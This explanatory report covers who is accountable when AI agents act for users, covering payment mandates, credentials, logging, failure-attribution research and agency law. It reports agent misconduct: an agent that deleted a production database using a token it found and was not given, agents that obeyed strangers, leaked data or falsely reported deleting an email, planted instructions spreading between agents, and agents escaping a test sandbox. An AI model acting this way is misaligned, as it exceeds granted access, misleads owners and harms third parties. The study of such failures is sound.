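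The table is adapted from an illustration by AGNTCY, whose identity service does not yet issue such tokens. The service can already allow or deny tools by name and ask a person to approve a particular call. AGNTCY lists three missing pieces: a way for A to declare the operation, a link between a person's approval and A2A's "authorization required" status, and a common format for the resulting token. Until deployers agree on these, each pair of companies must make its own arrangement, and an investigator may find that one company's record of approval is of little use to the next.

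### Signed payment mandates

Records of what the user approved are more developed for payments. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a signed digital document that authorises an agent to buy something. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to the alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The alliance is continuing the work in a group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa.

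AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows payment companies that the agent may pay for that purchase. Both contain a hash, which is a code computed from the contents of the merchant's signed checkout, so an approval fails the check if someone moves it to a different purchase.

If the traveller is present, the final checkout appears on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The traveller approves the items and price there, and the signed mandates go to the merchant and the payment companies, which return signed receipts.

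If the traveller will be absent, they sign "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a limit of £20 for parking at the north car park before 18:00. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. AP2 recommends giving them the shortest practical expiry. When the agent finds a £14 charge, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and payment companies use deterministic code to check the purchase against the traveller's conditions, and would reject a charge of £35.

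This is much stronger evidence than an OAuth token with a "make payments" scope. After a dispute, an investigator could compare the traveller's limits, the merchant's offer, the agent's choice and the receipts. If the agent paid £14 for the wrong day, the open mandate would show whether the traveller had specified a day.

The agent drafts the mandate, which is the set of conditions that the user signs. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what the user wants and the user to confirm it, for instance with a fingerprint. A hurried user could still approve a mistake, and the mandate would then be good evidence that the user consented to something they didn't want. AP2 also lets companies accept mandates signed by an approved agent provider instead of the user, in which case the record's reliability depends partly on the provider's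 honesty and accuracy.

The AP2 specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another or the rules for settling disputes. If agent A delegated a parking search to agent B, AP2 would not yet define how B receives a narrower version of A's mandate. A carmaker could use similar mandates for unlocking cars, with conditions on the time, place and number of attempts, but it would need its own format and checks.

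### Linking an agent to a responsible person

The tokens and mandates described so far identify an agent by its key or account, but don't show which model runs it or who must answer for it. AGNTCY issues a signed "badge" that links an agent to the organisation that published it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious credential with four layers: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a time-limited delegation from a human owner.

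Ramil and colleagues criticise earlier schemes that only record a model's fingerprint in a file, because an operator could register one model and secretly run another. Their behavioural layer compares the agent's conduct with its registered profile to detect such a swap. They prove security properties under stated assumptions. They chose not to rely on special hardware that could verify which program is running, which makes the scheme easier to adopt, but a replacement model that behaved normally until an important moment might go undetected.

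The "owner" is harder to identify in the traveller's case, because the traveller asked for the delivery but the deployer chose A's model, tools and approval rules. A credential that named only the traveller would direct attention to the person who knew least about how A works. The credential should name both, and record separately who gave the instruction and who configured the agent.

A signed statement of responsibility doesn't settle who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. The paper proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a registry links each AI system to an identified legal person. Machine-readable legal documents would accompany the system, and software would evaluate each act against them, including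 the legislation and court decisions that apply at the time.

For the car, this could give an investigator a named company to start with and a record of the rules the software applied. It would help less where the rules require interpretation. For example, a ban on unsafe stopping places is useful only if the software can recognise a cycle lane. Blycha and colleagues list agents outside the framework as one of its limits. They also list empirical testing as an open question, so there is no evidence yet that the architecture reduces harm or speeds up claims.

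### Valid permission and bad decisions

All these credentials can show that an agent has permission to act, but not that it is using good judgement. At 14:05, for example, B may hold a valid token to unlock car 27. If the courier has not arrived and a stranger is standing beside the car, unlocking it is a mistake, but every check in the table will still succeed.

The issuer could add a condition, such as requiring the courier's phone to be within ten metres of the car. This would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help if somebody else had the courier's phone near the car. Each condition needs a rule, a sensor to check it and someone to foresee the problem.

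In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation should cover responsibility, clear roles, monitoring and a judgement about whether the recipient is competent, as well as the transfer of a task and a credential. They recommend stricter controls for actions that nobody can undo. Locking a car is easy to reverse, but unlocking it is reversible only until someone takes something from inside.

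Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. In a chain of agents, A may pass an ambiguous request to B, who passes it to C, and each may comply because nothing in the request breaks a rule. The researchers want agents to stop in such cases and question the request or ask a person. They acknowledge that agents may not do this readily, since current models tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. The driving tests by Ramabadran and colleagues give another reason for doubt, because whether GPT-6 Astra would drive a real car depended heavily on how the researchers worded the situation.

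Narrow credentials remain useful because they limit the harm when an agent's judgement fails. The token in the table lasts seven minutes and covers only unlocking, so B's worst mistake with it is to unlock one car at the wrong moment. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation as evidence for task-bound permission. In that test, agents with a legitimate goal escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But they got around the controls by exploiting an unknown software flaw, rather than merely misusing a broad permission. A narrower token might have reduced what they could reach afterwards, but it would not have fixed the flaw.

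The scope of a credential is also evidence about the people who chose it. Suppose A needed only to unlock the car, but its deployer requested every vehicle command and the traveller clicked "allow". The consent screen and the token would record the scope that the deployer chose to request.

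## How delegated tasks go wrong and how the cause is traced

A delegated task can fail even when every credential is valid. Where the failure enters the chain affects who could have noticed it and stopped it. In the traveller's case, it could enter in seven ways:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | The traveller asks for "the north entrance" of a station that has two |
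| Wrong plan | The agent sends the car an hour early, so it waits where stopping is dangerous |
| Excessive permission | The agent can open the windows, though it only needs to move the car |
| Hostile content | A parking website contains hidden text telling the agent to unlock the doors |
| False report from a tool | The tool server replies that the car is locked when it isn't |
| Defect in the operated system | The car brakes too late |
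| Interaction between working parts | The car stops in a cycle lane, although the tool server and the car both worked as designed |

### Two weeks of trying to break agents

Most of these failures have happened to real agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory, and connected them to the chat platform Discord. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could also send it messages. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. They could run almost any command. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The eleven resulting case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

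One case began with an unclear instruction. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, but did not say when to stop. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process.

Another case involved a wrong plan. A researcher who was not the owner emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, asked it to keep the secret, and then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and did so after the researcher confirmed twice. The reset removed the agent's email connection, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash also reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. If another agent had delegated the deletion to Ash, that agent would have received the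 same false report.

Hostile content can spread between agents. One researcher planted a link to a "constitution" in an agent's memory. This was a document of rules that the researcher could keep editing from outside. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Planted text has also made an AI assistant operate devices in a home.

Some failures have little to do with the agent. For example, the Corolla in Ramabadran and colleagues' tests once went faster than the model had commanded. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reports that 12 of 100 failed runs on a tool-use test had causes other than the agent's behaviour. An investigator who assumes the AI is at fault would get those cases wrong.

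### The PocketOS deletion

Excessive permission did the most damage at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab did so in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Their accounts mostly agree.

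On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found one in a file on the machine where it was working, unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent used it to send a single deletion command to Railway's API.

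The volume held the live database. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, whereas its dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The recent backups appeared to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

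Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so Crane had also received a false report from a tool. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays deleting backups too.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The command and the token are better evidence of the cause than this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, because the model wrote it afterwards and it may not describe what led to the command.

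Four companies could have prevented the loss:

- PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and kept a recent backup with another provider.
- Cursor, the deployer, could have held the command until a person approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop destructive commands.
- Anthropic, the model developer, could have trained the model to stop and ask. The model already had written rules against destructive actions, from both Cursor and PocketOS, and did not follow them.
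- Railway could have delayed the deletion, and could have made the token's scope obvious when Crane created it.

The rental firms could have done nothing, and their customers even less.

Crane says that every Railway token has full access, while Abdelwahab says that customers can limit one to a workspace, a project or an environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that the setup page did not make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. A token limited to staging would probably have blocked the command.

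Railway seems to have had the easiest remedy, because it already offered the delay on its dashboard and extended it to the API within days. The delay also works regardless of why the agent sends the command. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes Railway as appearing to admit some culpability. In Railway's defence, the API treated the command as it would one from a deployment script, and customers relied on that behaviour. However, this agent decided what to delete on the spot, whereas a script's author decides in advance. The loss therefore came partly from an interaction between parts that worked as designed.

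### Agents that did not answer to their owners

The PocketOS agent acted without being asked, whereas the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study often obeyed almost anyone. Two of them ran most of the commands sent by a researcher who had no connection to their owner. The agent Ash gave another stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger claimed to be short of time. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal its owner's social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it.

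Shapira and colleagues conclude that people tend to hold the owner responsible, but the agents do not reliably act as if they answer to the owner. By default, the agents tried to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. But they refused to forge an email's sender or edit stored emails, and one agent, Ash, which had promised a stranger that it would leave a Discord server, stayed when its owner told it to.

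The researchers think part of the problem is built into language models, which receive an owner's instructions and a stranger's message both as text and cannot reliably verify who has authority over them. Better login checks would help, but a model could still obey text in a document it had permission to read.

The false report about the deleted email was also a failure of accountability, because the owner could not rely on the agent's account of what it had done. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault for the lost email setup lies with the stranger who requested the reset, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the model provider. The owner is a poor candidate for sole blame because the owner neither made the request nor knew about it.

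### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Responsibility can also lapse when every agent does the job it was given. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could meet both. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

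The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents had an estimated advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 once the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. Each agent in a team kept to its assigned part, which is often what a developer wants, so none checked the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from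 research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

The evidence is weaker for a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams scored between 3 and 17 points lower on safety, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also used only Anthropic's models.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. A deployer could do the same within its own system, for instance by making one agent responsible for checking that a destination is safe. But the systems handling the traveller's request belong to several companies, and a deployer can't authorize its safety lead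 to change the carmaker's software.

### What a log has to hold

To establish which party overlooked a problem, an investigator needs records of what each one received and did. For the traveller's car, the logs would have to contain:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The traveller's exact words and the deployer's standing instructions to the agent |
| Model version | The model that chose the action, and its settings |
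| Content read | The web pages, messages, tool descriptions and stored memories that the model received |
| Credential | Whose permission the agent used, with its scope and expiry time |
| Command | What the agent sent, and what the tool server sent on to the car |
| Reply | What each tool or machine reported back, including errors |
| Machine state | The car's position, speed, locks and sensor readings before and after the command |

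Every log entry also needs a time and a task identifier, or nobody can match the deployer's record of a request to the carmaker's record of a command. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing timestamps, session identifiers and model identifiers with the logs. Because these logs can contain private information, the paper suggests that incident reports could use redacted versions while companies keep fuller ones for investigators.

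An agent's memory needs particular care because it changes over time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends keeping a tamper-resistant record of those changes. When a researcher complained about a breach of privacy, an agent called Ash removed names and other details from its memory file and daily logs. A deployer should therefore keep a copy of both that the agent can't edit.

Some cars record whether a person or the system was driving, some laws require companies to keep logs, and courts can order their disclosure, but investigators can't recover information that nobody recorded. Ordinary monitoring often omits the most important information. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated tasks in which an agent system had to update a particular record. In 216 of the 312 runs, they planted a wrong reference at an early step, which caused no visible problem until a later step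 used it to change the wrong record. Five language models then tried to find the step where the error began.

With the full log, the models found that step in between 34 and 97 per cent of cases. Zhu and Pu then kept only fields that fit the generic categories of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. The models could still detect almost every failure, but they located its origin in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. Removing just the record of what each component had chosen reduced success to zero. Companies can record more than the standard fields, so these results apply more to minimal logging than to OpenTelemetry. In the traveller's case, a minimal log might show that the trip failed but not who chose the cycle lane.

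A failure is also easier to trace when the log includes what each agent read. An output such as "destination set" looks the same whether the agent misread a clear instruction or followed a bad one. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and used models to identify the responsible component and the decisive step. Given the complete log in one go, the models identified the right component in 62 per cent of cases and the right step in 28 per cent. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were 51 and 16 per cent.

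### Finding the faulty step automatically

Long logs are slow to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. Who&When, a dataset from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and the step of the first decisive error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods on this dataset, and they found the exact step in 30 to 36 per cent of runs.

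Zhang and colleagues then assembled 1,140 failures with much longer logs, averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the original error. One travel-planning agent, for example, recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights, and the mistake remained after later checks corrected a different part of the budget. The best existing method found the exact step where the error occurred in 13 per cent of these runs. The researchers' method, which compares suspicious steps with the instructions that preceded them, found it in 24 per cent. It identified the right role in 51 per cent of runs, but choosing the most common role for each type of task would have been right in 40 per cent.

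Scores can be much higher when researchers plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing an error, so the correct answer is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports finding the exact step in 91 per cent of the runs with text logs, but in only 27 per cent of the natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection.

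Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, offer an explanation for much of this difference. In two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, a simple classifier found 95 to 100 per cent of the planted errors from the wording of each step alone, without comparing it with earlier events. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these examples scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

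Duan and colleagues' method also scores each step by its own wording, so its 91 per cent may depend partly on similar clues. The 27 per cent is a better guide to how it would do after a real accident. Rerunning the system can help a little: when Chen and colleagues let a method restart a run from a suspected step and test what would have happened, its accuracy rose from 30 to 33 per cent. An investigator could rerun the traveller's assistant in this way, but could not rerun what the cyclist and the traffic did on the street.

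Automated investigators can also name a cause when the evidence doesn't support one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of logs that looked identical but recorded failures with different causes, so the only correct response was to decline to name one. Even when prompted to check that the evidence was sufficient, two of the five models tested named a single cause every time. A company could easily present such an answer as a finding against somebody else. These tools are more useful for suggesting where to look than for deciding who was at fault.

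People also find it hard to trace the cause of a failure. When two annotators independently studied the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they agreed on the responsible role in 66 per cent of comparisons and on the exact step in only 40 per cent. Some of the disagreement may arise because the cause depends on the rule used to choose it. Suppose agent A sends a dangerous destination to agent B, whose job includes checking destinations, and B passes it on. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the error lies in A's instruction, because B carried it out without repairing it. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the error lies with B, because the failure was still avoidable until B missed the problem. Two investigators with the same complete logs could therefore blame different companies.

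### Responsibility for accepting a result

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Burgess argues for looking first at the receiver of a result. The argument rests on promise theory, Burgess's account of how independent agents cooperate, which starts from the claim that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. A sender can offer a result but cannot make the receiver use it. Under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, the receiver is therefore responsible for accepting the result.

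Applied to an AI agent, the principle assigns responsibility at each handover. The software around the model is accountable for carrying out the actions the model proposes and for accepting the results that tools return. If a tool returns a false result, Burgess says, the agent has to reject it. The owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

Suppose the courier has delivered the parcel and the traveller's assistant sends a command to lock the car. The tool server replies "locked" without waiting for the car to confirm, but the command never reaches the car. The assistant tells the traveller that the car is locked, and somebody steals the parcel.

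Blaming the receiver is reasonable if it could have checked the reply. For example, the carmaker might offer a separate way to read the lock sensor that the deployer never connected. But if the tool server was the assistant's only source of information about the car, the assistant could not tell a false "locked" from a true one. It could have avoided the error only by distrusting every reply, which would have made it useless. The tool server's operator could have waited for the car's confirmation before reporting "locked".

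Burgess leaves providers some responsibility, for serious bugs and for failing to make their best effort to keep their promises. With that qualification, the operator is responsible for the false report, and the deployer is responsible for relying on it if a check was available. This result is more sensible, but it depends on who could have known the truth, and receiving the report does not show that a party could have known it.

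The PocketOS case supports the same conclusion. Railway received the deletion command and could have delayed it, so it makes sense to hold Railway responsible for accepting it. Railway then falsely indicated to Crane that the backups were unavailable. The principle would hold Crane responsible for believing this, although only Railway could have known otherwise. The cyclist, who is furthest downstream, never accepted anything.

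## When the user or the deploying business is responsible

An investigation may find that the agent chose badly, but an injured person cannot sue software. They have to sue a person or a company, and some of those defendants will try to blame the AI.

### Blaming the software

The best-known attempt by a business to avoid responsibility for its chatbot came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

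The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument, which it said amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the tribunal held the company responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a business whose agent makes payments or moves cars would find it even harder to argue that the customer should have checked.

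California has a similar rule by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Other defences remain, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If the cyclist were hurt in California, the deployer could not defend itself by arguing that the assistant chose the cycle lane on its own. It could still argue that the car's brakes failed or that nobody could have foreseen the bad coordinates. The word "used" seems to cover the traveller as well. AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the cyclist would still need a legal ground for suing, such as negligence.

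### How agency law works between people

Agency law deals with one person acting for another, so it is an obvious place to look for a ground for holding the user or deploying business responsible. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The principal must be able to give instructions, assess the work and end the relationship.

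An agent's actions bind the principal when the agent has actual authority. Actual authority covers actions the principal never mentioned if the agent reasonably believes the principal would consent to them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a courier charging $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The manager stressed the urgency and gave no other directions, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive one.

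Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look for an AI agent's authority in the user's commands, settings and habits. A traveller who has let an assistant pay for parking forty times without objecting would struggle to argue that the forty-first payment was unauthorised.

Apparent authority protects third parties when the principal's own conduct leads them to reasonably believe that the agent has permission to act. If a car park puts an AI agent on its website and the agent offers a customer half price, the customer can argue that the offer binds the car park even if the agent's private instructions prohibited discounts. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, for instance by knowingly keeping its benefits.

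For accidents, the most important rule is vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. A delivery company has to pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery round, even if it chose and trained the driver well. It usually does not have to pay if the driver had abandoned the round for purposes entirely unconnected with work. The rule applies to workers whose employer has the right to control how they do the work, and usually not to independent contractors.

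### Should the same rules apply to AI agents?

There is a good case for applying them. The deployer and the user choose to delegate and gain from it, while the cyclist does neither. Agency law already has a method for interpreting vague instructions, which AI agents often receive. And if a deployer were liable for its agent as an employer is for a driver, the cyclist would only have to show that the agent drove, or sent the car, in a way that would be careless in a person, not find a careless decision in the deployer's development process.

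Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, describe several scholars who lean toward this view. Jonathan Zittrain wants society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. That would address a gap, since the test for actual authority depends on what the agent believed, and it is unclear whether a program believes anything.

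Desai and Riedl think that equating human and software agents is a mistake. A human agent extends the principal's legal personality, while software is a tool that extends what the principal can do. The threat of dismissal, lawsuits and sometimes punitive damages keeps human agents in line, but it doesn't deter a program. Desai and Riedl also worry that calling software a representative could lead to legal personhood for it, with rights and liability shields that would make the people behind it less accountable. Air Canada's defence shows that a company may try to avoid liability this way even with a simple chatbot.

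They would rather control AI agents by technical means. For example, an API can reject a command, which they consider arguably stronger than punishing a human agent afterwards. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. In particular, they say developers should train models to follow something like an agent's duty of loyalty, which requires putting the principal's interests first. They observe that computer science's theory of agents lacks this duty and contains little about third parties.

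The *Restatement* supports them on the central point. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as any other tool's.

However, their point about incentives is less persuasive. Making an employer pay for a driver's carelessness also influences the employer, who decides whom to hire and how to supervise them. A deployer that had to pay for its agent's errors would likewise have reason to test the agent and limit its tools, even if the agent itself could not be deterred. A court could also attribute an agent's acts to the deployer without giving the agent any rights. As for APIs, Railway's accepted the command that deleted PocketOS's database, and an agent that operates a website through the screen may not use an API at all.

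The harder problem for the cyclist is that software cannot commit a legal wrong for which the deployer could be held liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI systems for this reason. Unless a court or legislature changes this, a cyclist suing the deployer would normally have to show that the deployer itself was negligent. The rules on authority are easier to adapt, because they mostly determine whether a customer or supplier can hold the principal to a deal.

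### Workday as the employer's agent

A court has already applied agency law to one AI supplier by treating the company, rather than its software, as the agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from the software company Workday. He was rejected every time and sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions.

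In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of *Mobley v. Workday* proceed. US discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants. The judge distinguished tools that rigidly apply an employer's criteria from tools that take part in the decision. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

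Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because it suggests that an AI supplier can be directly liable alongside the business that uses its product. The cyclist could not use this argument because it depends on the wording of discrimination law. But the case is a warning to suppliers of AI agents, who usually advertise their products as able to make decisions.

### When an agent's order binds the user

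US law had rules for contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or saw the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

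The electronic agent in these statutes is a tool, despite its name. If the traveller tells the assistant to pay for parking and it buys a £14 ticket, the contract is normally between the traveller and the car park.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that it adopted in 2024. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it. If that person could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party may not rely on it. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

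Suppose the assistant buys an annual permit for £1,400 instead of a day ticket. The Uniform Act lets an individual undo the effect of a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This helps a traveller who clicks the wrong button on an automated website, but it does not clearly help one whose own assistant makes the error, because that traveller made no mistake in dealing with the car park.

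The traveller would then have to rely on the general law of mistake. In the United States, a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption can cancel a contract if they did not bear the risk of the mistake and either the other party had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. A car park that sells annual permits every day would have no reason to suspect a mistake if the assistant bought one, but it would if the assistant bought 300 single-day tickets for one car on the same day. The results would probably be the same under the UNCITRAL rule.

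In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software makes a trade. After a technical failure on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. Because the software was deterministic, the court asked what its programmer had known, and found that the programmer had not known buyers would be trading by mistake. This test is hard to apply to a language model, since no programmer decides in advance what it will buy or which offers it will accept.

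An agent may also click "I agree" on terms that its user never sees. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that it is unsettled whether the user has then received notice of the terms or given informed consent. If not, a business that lets agents buy from it cannot be sure that its terms apply, but if so, users may be agreeing to arbitration clauses and automatic renewals without knowing that the terms exist.

### A user who switches off confirmations

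A user can also be liable for carelessness. Anyone using a tool that could foreseeably hurt people, such as an assistant that can move a car, generally has to take reasonable care. If the traveller switched off the confirmation screen that normally appears before each trip, whether that was careless depends on what a reasonable person would have known about the danger. For example, a Tesla owner who ignored Teslemetry's advice to keep approvals on would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen the agent unlocking the car.

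The cyclist would also have to show that the missing confirmation made a difference. If the screen would have shown only "Send car to north entrance?", the traveller would have approved the trip and the accident would still have happened. If it would have shown a map with the destination in a cycle lane, the traveller might have noticed. The deployer's choice of what to show therefore affects the user's liability as well as its own. A claim against the deployer is also more plausible if its app asked for approval so often that most people turned the feature off, or put a "don't ask again" button on the first screen.

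Users' carelessness can also reduce what they recover for their own losses. Suppose a thief takes £600 of belongings after the assistant unlocks the car, and a court finds the traveller one-quarter responsible for the loss because they disabled confirmations. The traveller would recover £450 from the deployer. A few US states still follow an older rule that bars a careless claimant from recovering anything.

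### Terms that shift the loss

The deployer's terms may reduce that £450 further. They might make the user responsible for everything the agent does, require constant supervision or cap the deployer's liability at the price of the subscription. Businesses bargain over similar terms with each other. Frankfurt Kurnit expects AI suppliers to disclaim liability, limit damages and require their customers to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises the agent. A deployer that accepted this condition and then let the agent act alone could lose its claim against the supplier if something went wrong.

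Such terms cannot bind regulators, and Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts may be suspicious when a company disclaims responsibility for an agent that it designed or controlled in practice. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use its consumer terms to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and unfair terms do not bind consumers. American courts tend to enforce consumer terms more readily, though they can reject unconscionable ones. The cyclist never agreed to the deployer's terms, so the terms matter mainly for users' financial losses, such as the unwanted £1,400 permit.

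### When a platform refuses the user's agent

A business may not want to deal with an agent even if the user has given it full permission. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for the user. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

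Amazon tried to block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the assistant's activity and breaking the store's conditions of use. It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, which raised the question of whether the user's authorisation was enough.

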